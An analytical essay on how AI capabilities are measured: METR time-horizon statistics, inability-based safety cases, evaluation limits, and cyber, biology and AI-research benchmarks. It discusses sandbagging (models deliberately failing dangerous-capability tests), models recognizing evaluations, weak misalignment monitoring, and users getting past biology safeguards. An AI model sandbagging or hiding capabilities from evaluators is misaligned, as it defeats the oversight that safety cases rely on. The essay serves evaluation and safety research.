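The correction for human times addresses noise in those times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the true value and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. With this much noise, the tasks that appear longest tend to have times that are too high, which inflates the strongest models' horizons. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. It warns against relying on the exact results, because adding that much noise sometimes made no difference and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

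METR found that estimates from reasonable alternatives generally stayed within its confidence intervals. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes in the bottom row of the table is at the lower limit, and most of the alternatives METR tried also lowered the estimate.

### A horizon relative to a distribution of tasks

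Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, make the dependence on tasks part of the definition. They start from a distribution of tasks, D. The success curve p(t) is a model's average chance of passing a task drawn from D, among those that take a person time *t*. The *q*-horizon is the time at which this curve equals *q*:

*q*-horizon = p⁻¹(q)

The curve has to fall steadily as tasks get longer, or the horizon might not be unique. Under this definition, a model has a different horizon for every D.

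Suppose that a model passes 80% of tidy two-hour tasks and 20% of messy ones. If D contains equal numbers of each, the model passes half of all two-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is two hours. If three quarters of the tasks are tidy, it passes 65% overall, and with a slope of 0.6 its horizon is about 5.6 hours. If only a quarter are tidy, its horizon is about 43 minutes, which is about an eighth as long, even though its pass rate on each kind of task is the same.

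Nguyen and Fithian also checked METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the line with a flexible curve that never falls, shared by all 26 models in the data. Their fuller version gives every task its own difficulty, allows tasks in the same family to resemble one another, and accounts for how often repeated runs agree. When tested on task families left out of the fitting, the new curves did better on average than the straight line on all 12 measures of prediction.

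The curve relating a task's difficulty for AI models to the time it takes people is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 25-minute task is on average barely harder for models than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. In the flat stretch, a small change in a model's success rate also shifts its estimated 50% horizon a lot. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, including GPT-4, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

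Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon. After rescaling, the abilities almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996. By forcing a straight line through the flat stretch, METR seems to have produced a good chart of general ability on its tasks, but with labels in minutes that are wrong for models of the GPT-4 era. Equal steps on the published chart correspond fairly well to equal gains in ability, which would not be true if the chart showed accurate horizons.

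The near match was found on these 228 tasks and may not hold for others. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. If it leveled off again between one week and one month, for example, a modest gain in ability would make the horizon jump from one week to one month.

### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear goals and automatic scoring. In other domains, METR found similar exponential growth but different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Even within software, models did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

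Time horizons work poorly in some domains. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which human time had little relation to AI success on tasks that involve understanding video, and a study of a broad range of paid work that found the same. If success hardly depends on how long a task takes a person, the curve of success against human time is almost flat, and a slight change in the tasks can greatly shift the time at which it crosses 50%.

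*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. Naam had no METR measurements for these models, so he predicted their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. Naam attributes the gap to task selection, because benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and these leave out the messiness of real work.

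With a slope of 0.6, a 33-fold gap is what one would see if a model passed 80% of METR-style tasks of a certain length and 33% of internal tasks of the same length. That difference is large but unsurprising between tidy and untidy tasks, so the gap need not mean that either figure is badly wrong. The comparison also has a sampling problem, because employees choose what to give the model and some of their requests may be impossible. Naam's figures are good evidence against using METR's horizons to predict how models will do on a company's daily work, but they don't show that METR mismeasured horizons on its own kind of task.

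### The November 2026 update

By May 2026 the suite had become too easy for the strongest models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the paper's full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

METR's update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that leading models can complete doubles roughly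 every 3.6 months.

That is about 110 days, compared with 89 days for models since 2024 in the January release. The tasks have changed again, as have the models, and in January a change of tasks was enough to move the doubling time by about 20 days, so the difference doesn't show that progress has slowed.

The open-ended tasks cover a part of AI research that automatic scoring had excluded. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Faisal is harsher, reporting that no model cleared the bar on work that depends on judgment.

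Ratings like these can show improvement, but they can't be used to fit the logistic curve, which requires passes and failures on tasks of many different lengths. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore can't be applied to judgment. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Similarly, OpenAI has reported that its models do less well on work its employees assigned than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

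### Is the trend firmer than the estimates?

Critics of METR's time-horizon chart have long complained that it is based on too few long tasks. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot*, a post from December 2025, pointed out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and said there wasn't enough data for reliable conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR, concedes much of this and does not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of the times humans need for them are guesses. Critics also object to the tasks' topics, which are close to what AI companies most want their models to do well.

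METR argues that the trend is more certain than any single horizon. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Even if every estimated horizon were ten times too long, models would reach any given true horizon only 3.3 doublings later than the chart suggests, which is about two years if horizons double every seven months and about one year if they double every 109 days.

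ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 29, 2026), supports this. METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes a human as exact, although the estimate may rest on a few attempts or a guess. METR also ignores people who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

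The horizons themselves were less stable. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that some people failed is probably longer than an estimate based only on successful attempts. METR's correction for noise had lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%. Both corrections are reasonable, but they change the horizons in opposite directions, so it is hard to say whether the published horizons are too long or too short.

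An error that grows with task length does change the slope. Suppose the true horizon of the best models has gone from 4 minutes to 8 hours, but the recorded times for the longest tasks are twice what they should be. The chart will show a rise from 4 minutes to 16 hours, which is 7.9 doublings instead of 6.9, so the doubling time will look about 13% shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which can't be tested without more data from METR. If it did, the recorded times for the long tasks are too short compared with the rest, and growth has been faster than the chart shows.

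All of these checks also kept METR's tasks the same. When METR changed the tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, twice the largest change in ErnestScribbler's analysis. So the evidence for rapid exponential growth on this type of task is strong, but the estimated rate depends more on the tasks than on the human timings.

It is less clear how far the trend extends to other types of task. METR cites the similar growth it found in other domains. A critic at Transformer, an AI news outlet, replies that those benchmarks have the same weaknesses as METR's, because many of the human times are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. Agreement among measurements with the same flaws is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones. Naam reports that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between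 June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the difference lasts, the horizon's growth rate, as well as its level, depends on the tasks sampled.

Forecasting also requires an assumption about tasks longer than any in the data. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's January data. The models fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but very different forecasts.

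## What does it show when a model fails every dangerous-capability task?

METR can estimate a time horizon only for a model that passes some tasks and fails others. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities may find that a model fails every task, and may want to conclude that it is safe to release. The developer has to argue for that conclusion, because failing the test tasks doesn't by itself show that the model can't cause harm outside the test.

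### The steps of an inability argument

AI developers borrowed the safety case from older industries. Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt it formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case normally covers a given use in a given operating environment. An inability argument is broader, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the claim that AI systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with all restrictions removed. The paper compares this to trusting that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant.

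Their argument has six steps. A "red team" is a group that looks for ways to cause harm, and a "proxy task" is a safe stand-in for something too dangerous to test directly.

| Step | Role of the choice of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. A red team identifies strategies for causing unacceptable outcomes. | Sets the domain, since a strategy nobody thought of gets no tasks |
| 2. The red team designs proxy tasks such that a model that fails them can't carry out the strategies. | Decisive |
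| 3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after training to do them. | None, because the claim covers only the tasks tested |
| 4. That training reliably brings out the model's ability. | Small, because the claim is mostly about test conditions |
| 5. The model will stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it. | Moderate, because easier tasks can show how far the model is from danger |
| 6. The red team is about as good at finding strategies as users and the AI systems are. | Sets the domain, as in step 1 |

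A score of zero is evidence for step 3 only. Clymer and colleagues illustrate step 2 with some proxy tasks, which can differ greatly from the harm. In one example, the harm is an AI system that survives and makes money on the internet until it has built up significant resources. The proxy task is to use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to hacking. Its main claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It separates novel attacks, which nobody can list in advance and developers have to watch for after release, from conventional attacks, which evaluators can test for. It divides conventional attacks into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, an AI system might help a technically minded person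 who isn't a security expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks for this risk are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a text string hidden in a target system.

Under this template, the model can pass some exercises as long as it doesn't raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Evaluators ideally measure that level by giving the exercises to people. Each stage also depends on side-claims, including that the developer picked the right risk models and that the exercises predict success in real attacks. Goemans and colleagues list the main doubts about each stage, including that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on.

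### Counting zero successes

Suppose a model makes 10 runs at each of 30 hacking tasks and fails all 300. The calculation behind the 300 straight passes needed to show a 99% success rate works for failures too. If the true success rate is *p* and the model had *n* independent chances, the probability of no successes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives a 95% upper limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

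The answer depends on what counts as an independent chance:

| Unit counted | Number | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 300 | 1.0% |
| Tasks | 30 | 9.5% |
| Task families | 5 | 45% |

The 1% limit is valid for the domain only if the model has the same small chance of success on every task. If the model always passes or always fails each task, ten runs of a task give no more information than one. Counting tasks rather than runs avoids this assumption. The 9.5% limit is on the share of the domain's tasks that the model would solve at least once in ten runs, and generalized accuracy can't be higher than that share. The 45% limit applies if the tasks come from five families of six and the model passes or fails each family as a unit.

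Scores that are all zero can't show whether to count tasks or families, but results from stronger models on the same tasks would help. If those models usually pass or fail all six tasks in a family together, 45% is closer to the truth.

All three limits assume that the evaluator drew the tasks, or the families, at random from the domain. If the developer was three times as likely to include a task that the model fails as one that it solves, the limit of 9.5% rises to 24%. Removing tasks that this model solves could guarantee a score near zero, whatever the model can do elsewhere. If the tasks resemble those used to train models, a model that fails all of them would probably do no better elsewhere, and the limit is conservative.

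The limits also apply only to the conditions of the test, and they assume that the grader would have recognized a success.

### Attackers don't choose routes at random

Even a correct limit on the average may be a limit on the wrong quantity. An attacker needs only one route that works. If a model can exploit 10% of the possible routes into a network, and an attacker has it try 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one works is

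1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The test with 30 tasks can't rule this out, since a model that succeeds on 9.5% of routes would still give the attacker an 86% chance. The attacker's chance stays below 5% only if the model succeeds on no more than about 0.26% of routes. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 1,170 independent tasks with no successes.

When tasks are similar, the evaluator's estimate is less certain because there are fewer independent observations, but an attacker also gains less from persistence. If the 20 routes formed five families, and all the routes in a family were open or closed together, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 88% to 41%. Both figures ignore the possibility that a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

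For some harms, the average instead overstates what a model can do. An attack may require several steps that must all succeed. A model that passes each of five steps half of the time scores 50% on a benchmark of those steps but completes the attack only about 3% of the time. If it always passes four of the steps but never the fifth, it scores 80% and never completes the attack.

Retries can undo much of this protection. If the attacker could make four independent attempts at each of the five steps, the chance of completing the chain would rise from 3% to 72%. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because models tend to get the same result each time they repeat a task. A skilled attacker can also do a step the model fails, so a model that fails one of the five steps may still save them most of the work.

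An evaluator therefore has to know how tasks combine into an attack to infer much about danger from a score. Goemans and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they warn that, because of interaction effects, adding up scores within or between sets of tasks may not capture a model's real-world ability.

### Tasks that are necessary and easier

The best defense of inability arguments is that they don't need a representative sample of tasks. If a task is necessary for a harm and easier than the harm itself, a model that can't do the task can't cause the harm, so in principle one such task is enough. For example, a model that can't work out what a ten-line program does won't find a new flaw in an operating system.

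Step 2 of Clymer and colleagues' argument has this form. Goemans and colleagues reason similarly when they tell developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. They argue that a system that can't enable even these is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways. Clymer and colleagues also recommend testing easier versions of a dangerous task to show a margin of safety. For example, if a model can manage only a simplified exercise with hints, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that exercise and an unaided attack on a real network.

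The logic is valid, so the dispute is about what shows that a task is necessary and easier.

Necessity is hard to establish because most harms can happen in several ways. Some break-ins require finding a software flaw, but an attacker with a stolen password doesn't need one. Even when an attack requires a task, a person may be able to do it for the model. For example, an AI system that can't open a Mechanical Turk account could ask someone to open one. Goemans and colleagues accept a proxy task if it resembles a necessary step or strongly predicts success at one. Prediction is a weaker standard because a model could fail the proxy task and still complete the step.

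"Easier" has to mean easier for the model, and results on the Remote Labor Index suggest that the time a person needs for a task poorly predicts this. A model that struggles with the buttons on a website might still write good attack code, so failing the Mechanical Turk task would be weak evidence about its hacking ability.

Evaluators can check the order of difficulty on other models by looking for any that pass the harder task but fail the easier one. If 20 models pass the harder task and all pass the easier one too, then by the formula above, up to 14% of models that pass the harder task could still fail the easier one. That figure assumes the 20 are independent draws from the models the claim is about, but models trained on similar data by similar methods are hardly independent, so sampling models raises the same problem as sampling tasks. The harder task is also only a stand-in for the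 real harm, because nobody can safely test models on that.

This makes the defense strongest for very weak models. If a model fails every simplified version of every step, an evaluator can be wrong about which steps are necessary and still correctly conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Once the model passes the easier tasks, the argument no longer applies, although passing them doesn't show that the model is dangerous. This is why Clymer and colleagues rate dangerous-capability evaluations as strong evidence that scales badly. They expect that AI systems able to automate half of all cognitive work would have some of the dangerous capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early safety cases will argue that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, and that later ones will argue that its dangerous capabilities won't be used to cause unacceptable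 harm.

### One level of elicitation

All 300 runs in the example may have used the same scaffold, tools and time limit. Elicitation is then a facet fixed at one setting, and a single missing tool could have caused every failure. If scaffolds were drawn at random from a pool, the 300 runs would count as only one observation, and the upper limit on the share of scaffolds that would produce a success would be 95%.

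Attackers don't pick scaffolds at random either, so evaluators try to find the best one. Goemans and colleagues say that evaluators should match their effort to the attacker in the risk model, doing more for a sophisticated group than for an amateur. The most demanding standard includes tools such as a web browser, agent software and extra training. Evaluators should keep improving the setup on a separate set of practice tasks until the model no longer fails for spurious reasons and further work makes little difference. Tuning the setup on the test tasks would seriously weaken a claim that a model is capable, but it matters less in an inability argument because it can only make the model look more dangerous.

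Clymer and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning the best available check. Evaluators do the proxy tasks themselves, train the model on records of their work, and test it again. If it still fails, it probably lacks the ability, at least by the methods in the records. They regard failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its successes, as weaker evidence, because a model that never succeeds gets no rewards to learn from.

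Fine-tuning can miss an ability if the model could do the task in a way that nobody demonstrated, if the demonstrations are too few or too similar, or if the training itself goes wrong. Goemans and colleagues add that a government with a private database of software vulnerabilities could train the model better than the evaluators did. They suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to allow for some improvement after the test. A score of zero gives evaluators little help in choosing that threshold, because it doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding. Partial credit or easier versions of the tasks would show this.

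A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that models might recognize evaluations more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than the company believed. Sandbagging would be the extreme case of a task family, because all 300 failures would have a single cause and so amount to one observation.

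### How much confidence a safety case earns

The upper limits above describe uncertainty about a success rate. Evaluators also need to know how likely it is that the whole argument holds. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to estimate this probability for the hacking template. They compare confidence in the argument to a weather forecaster's record of being right, which is separate from the forecast itself.

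Barrett and colleagues analyzed a small fragment of the safety case. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. Being 95% confident in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If the evaluator were only 95% confident in each, confidence in the conclusion would be about 70%. A full argument with 30 components would require about 99.8% confidence in each to reach the same 95%.

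It is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure that a set of capture-the-flag exercises represents real attacks. Barrett and colleagues point out that their result assumes the components are independent and all needed. They add that several different arguments for the same claim might do better. They cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and only one positively. The developers of the method that Barrett and colleagues used recommend using its numbers only for comparisons, such as deciding which doubt to investigate first.

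The comparison helps evaluators choose the next test. Under the method, a second piece of evidence adds most when, given the first, it would be likely if the claim were true and unlikely if it were false. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model would fail every task, while a dangerous one would have a 30% chance of failing them all because the tasks missed what it can do. If the model scores zero, the evaluator's estimate should fall to about 7%.

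A second set of tasks in the same style would probably miss the same dangerous models as the first. If it had a 90% chance of missing a dangerous model that the first set missed, a second failure on every task would lower the probability that the model is dangerous only to 6.3%. The evaluator could instead run an experiment in which novices attempt an attack with the model's help. If that experiment had only a 30% chance of missing such a model, a null result would lower the probability to 2.2%. These probabilities are invented, but the ranking of the two options depends only on which test is less likely to miss a dangerous model that the first set missed.

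### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's risk report of August 14, 2026, still relied heavily on its models' limited capability. The report covers the period to July 15 and rates as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, or models acting against their developers' intentions, in high-stakes settings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the rating in February was "very low". Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and its other claims concern the models' alignment and the company's safeguards.

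Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

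The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions.

If the conclusion rests mainly on limited capability, it is only as reliable as the capability tests, and it will stop holding as models improve. Another part of Anthropic's report, on the risk that AI automates research and development, shows signs of this. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests for this risk have saturated, so the "low" rating carries less conviction. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

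METR had been more critical of the February version of that section, which argued that the risk was very low. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. A rating can be correct even when the argument for it is weak, and the October review took much the same position on misalignment.

### What the EU code asks of evaluations

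The European Commission released a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies can also show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose AI have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later.

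The Code is most specific about elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign it must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Elicitation must match the abilities of likely misusers as well as the model's expected use. Examples of these methods include adjusting the computing power available during a test, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. One practice the institute found in developers' reports is "pass@5", which counts a task as passed if any of five attempts succeeds. If an attacker is willing to keep trying, this figure is more relevant than the average over five runs.

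These requirements address the fourth step of the inability argument much more directly than the second. A company could meet them all while testing its model on tasks chosen because they were easy to grade.

The Code also requires evaluations by independent outsiders, who may question the choice of tasks. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, lists two exemptions, one for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator and one for models that are "similarly safe" to a model already shown to comply. Whether a model is similarly safe depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. That comparison is informative only if at least one of the models sometimes passes the tasks, because a benchmark on which both score zero can't distinguish a model that is close to succeeding from one that is far from it.

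## How well do convenient task sets reflect cyber, biological and AI-research capability?

In hacking, biology and AI research, models did well on tasks that were easy to build and grade before they did well on more realistic ones. High scores on the easier tasks therefore tended to overstate what models could do in practice. By 2026 the leading models passed most of the dangerous-capability tasks that were easy to build and grade, so evaluators could no longer learn much from them about further progress.

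### Hacking exercises and simulated networks

Many hacking tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions, which are convenient because the organizers have already written the exercises and a program can check whether the model found a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the developer's published report on a new model) lists tests in standard competition categories such as web security and cryptography, along with Cybench, a public set of competition exercises. Other evaluators ask the model to reproduce a known software flaw, which it may have read about in training.

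In both cases the model starts with the information that there is something to find. Someone breaking into a company, by contrast, has to discover what is worth attacking and then move from one machine to the next, often over days.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking exercises and simulated networks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 73% of expert-level exercises; no model could pass any before April 2025. One simulated network, The Last Ones, has no defenders and requires 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next. It had already saturated Anthropic's own hacking tests, as Mowshowitz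 notes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, but it averaged only 16 steps, half of the total.

The model's 73% pass rate on expert exercises overestimates its chance of taking over the network, but multiplying that rate across the attack's 32 steps gives a far too low estimate. If every step were as hard as an expert exercise and one failure ended the attack, the model would succeed about once in 24,000 attempts. It actually succeeded in 3 out of 10, which corresponds to about 96% per step. Many of the steps are presumably easier than expert exercises, and the model can try again when something fails.

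Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate on this one network runs from 11% to 60%. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, later completed the attack on the same network in 1 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, it had a 35% chance of failing all ten, and the evaluators could then have reported that it couldn't do the attack.

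The simulated networks also bias the results. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start, nobody defends it, and setting off alarms carries no penalty, so AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. But AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance rose by about the same amount with every doubling of computing effort and did not plateau. An attacker with a larger computing budget could therefore do better than the model did in the test.

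In the first round of tests, Mythos Preview never completed AISI's other network, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so its score of zero revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment, and AISI warned against concluding that it lacked that ability. In May 2026, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Mythos Preview had completed both networks. The news site tokenfeed gives the counts as 6 of 10 for the company network and 3 of 10 for the industrial one, and attributes the improvement to a newer version of the model.

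The same two versions caused a dispute about whether Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the earlier version was about equal to GPT-5.5, while the later one was much better at developing attacks. The convenient benchmarks first used for the comparison understated this gap because scores on many of them were already close to the maximum. Newer, harder benchmarks showed the difference.

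None of this overturned a published safety clearance. The formal risk determinations in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview concern autonomy and chemical and biological weapons, so they didn't depend on hacking exercises. AISI claimed only that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once given access, and AISI's later results strengthened that claim.

### Biology questions and laboratory work

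Written questions are the easiest way to test whether a model knows dangerous biology, because specialists write them once and a program can grade every new model's answers. On these questions, models overtook experts early. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A year later, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on a set of virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221.

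The questions leave out manual skill, getting hold of materials, and noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. They also test the model alone, whereas the feared harm involves a person who uses the model's advice. Researchers have therefore run trials in which some people have an AI model and others don't:

| Trial | Participants | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, June to August 2025 | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI completed the core tasks, 6.6% without |
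| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 12 PhD-level biologists with the model, 6 with internet only | A written protocol, up to 16 hours | An average of 4.3 critical failures with the model, significantly better protocols than without |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 10 PhD-level biologists, all with the model | A detailed written plan, up to 16 hours | No plan both gained much from the model and was likely to work |

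Only the first of these required laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. The tasks together modeled a workflow in virology. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, and the investigators didn't know which group each person was in. Neither the completion rate nor the success rate on individual tasks differed significantly between the groups.

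This result is weak evidence because the percentages represent only nine people who finished, four with AI and five without. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favor of the internet group to 7 points in favor of the AI group, so AI could have doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. The complete workflow was so hard for novices that, like a benchmark on which nearly every model scores zero, it was a poor measure of differences. Partial progress was more informative. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps, though not by a statistically significant margin.

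AI helps novices much more with written work than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices with and without AI on several computer-based biology benchmarks and found that AI substantially improved their performance. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. Since novices can evidently get useful answers, the small effect in the laboratory is probably due to the difficulty of carrying out the work. But the studies used different people and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate that cause.

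Anthropic's trials fall between questions and laboratory work. In the protocol trial, graders checked each submission for 18 errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 errors per submission a notable capability. The average was 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Oddly, people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor. Those in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of three, and each group had only ten people, so chance or conditions can evidently move the average by about one error. Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.5 is only slightly larger than that. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be hard for experts to carry out.

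The question sets therefore overstated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory in mid-2025, but the trial was too small to measure by how much. The comparison doesn't cover experts, who already have the manual skills, or the stronger models released since.

Anthropic used the question sets cautiously in its safety judgments. For known weapons, it finds it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview crosses its threshold, but applies its safeguards anyway. If high scores exaggerate the danger here, the safeguards block legitimate users unnecessarily. Anthropic's judgment that the model does not cross the threshold for new weapons is riskier, because it relies on the model's capability being limited. That judgment rested mainly on the trials and on a panel of more than a dozen experts. Anthropic would have treated the capability as plausible if at least a third of the experts had given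 the model the highest rating for usefulness. None did, and the median rating was 2 out of 4.

### AI-research tasks and their saturation

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated AI research. Under the version in force in April 2026, a model would cross this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling the pace.

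For earlier models, Anthropic relied on a suite of self-contained research problems that software can score, such as making a program run faster or speeding up the training of a small language model. Failure on these problems was evidence that a model lacked the capability, but this argument stopped working when models began to pass. On the program-speed task, Anthropic treats a 200-fold improvement as equivalent to eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold improvement as equivalent to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with the standard scaffold, just short of the eight-hour mark, and 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, past the 40-hour mark.

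Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds, and Anthropic concluded that the suite "no longer provides evidence" that models fall short of the capability threshold. Its main argument for inability had to come from elsewhere:

| Date | Main evidence | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system cards | Failures on automated research tasks | Models lack abilities that research acceleration requires |
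| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | Survey of 16 employees | Not at or very close to full automation of research |
| April 2026, Mythos Preview | Everyday use, a survey of 18 employees, interviews, and a trend in benchmark scores | Threshold not crossed, with less confidence than for any earlier model |
| August 2026 | Estimates of how much AI speeds up research | Research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2" |
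| November 2026 | Statement to prospective investors | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |

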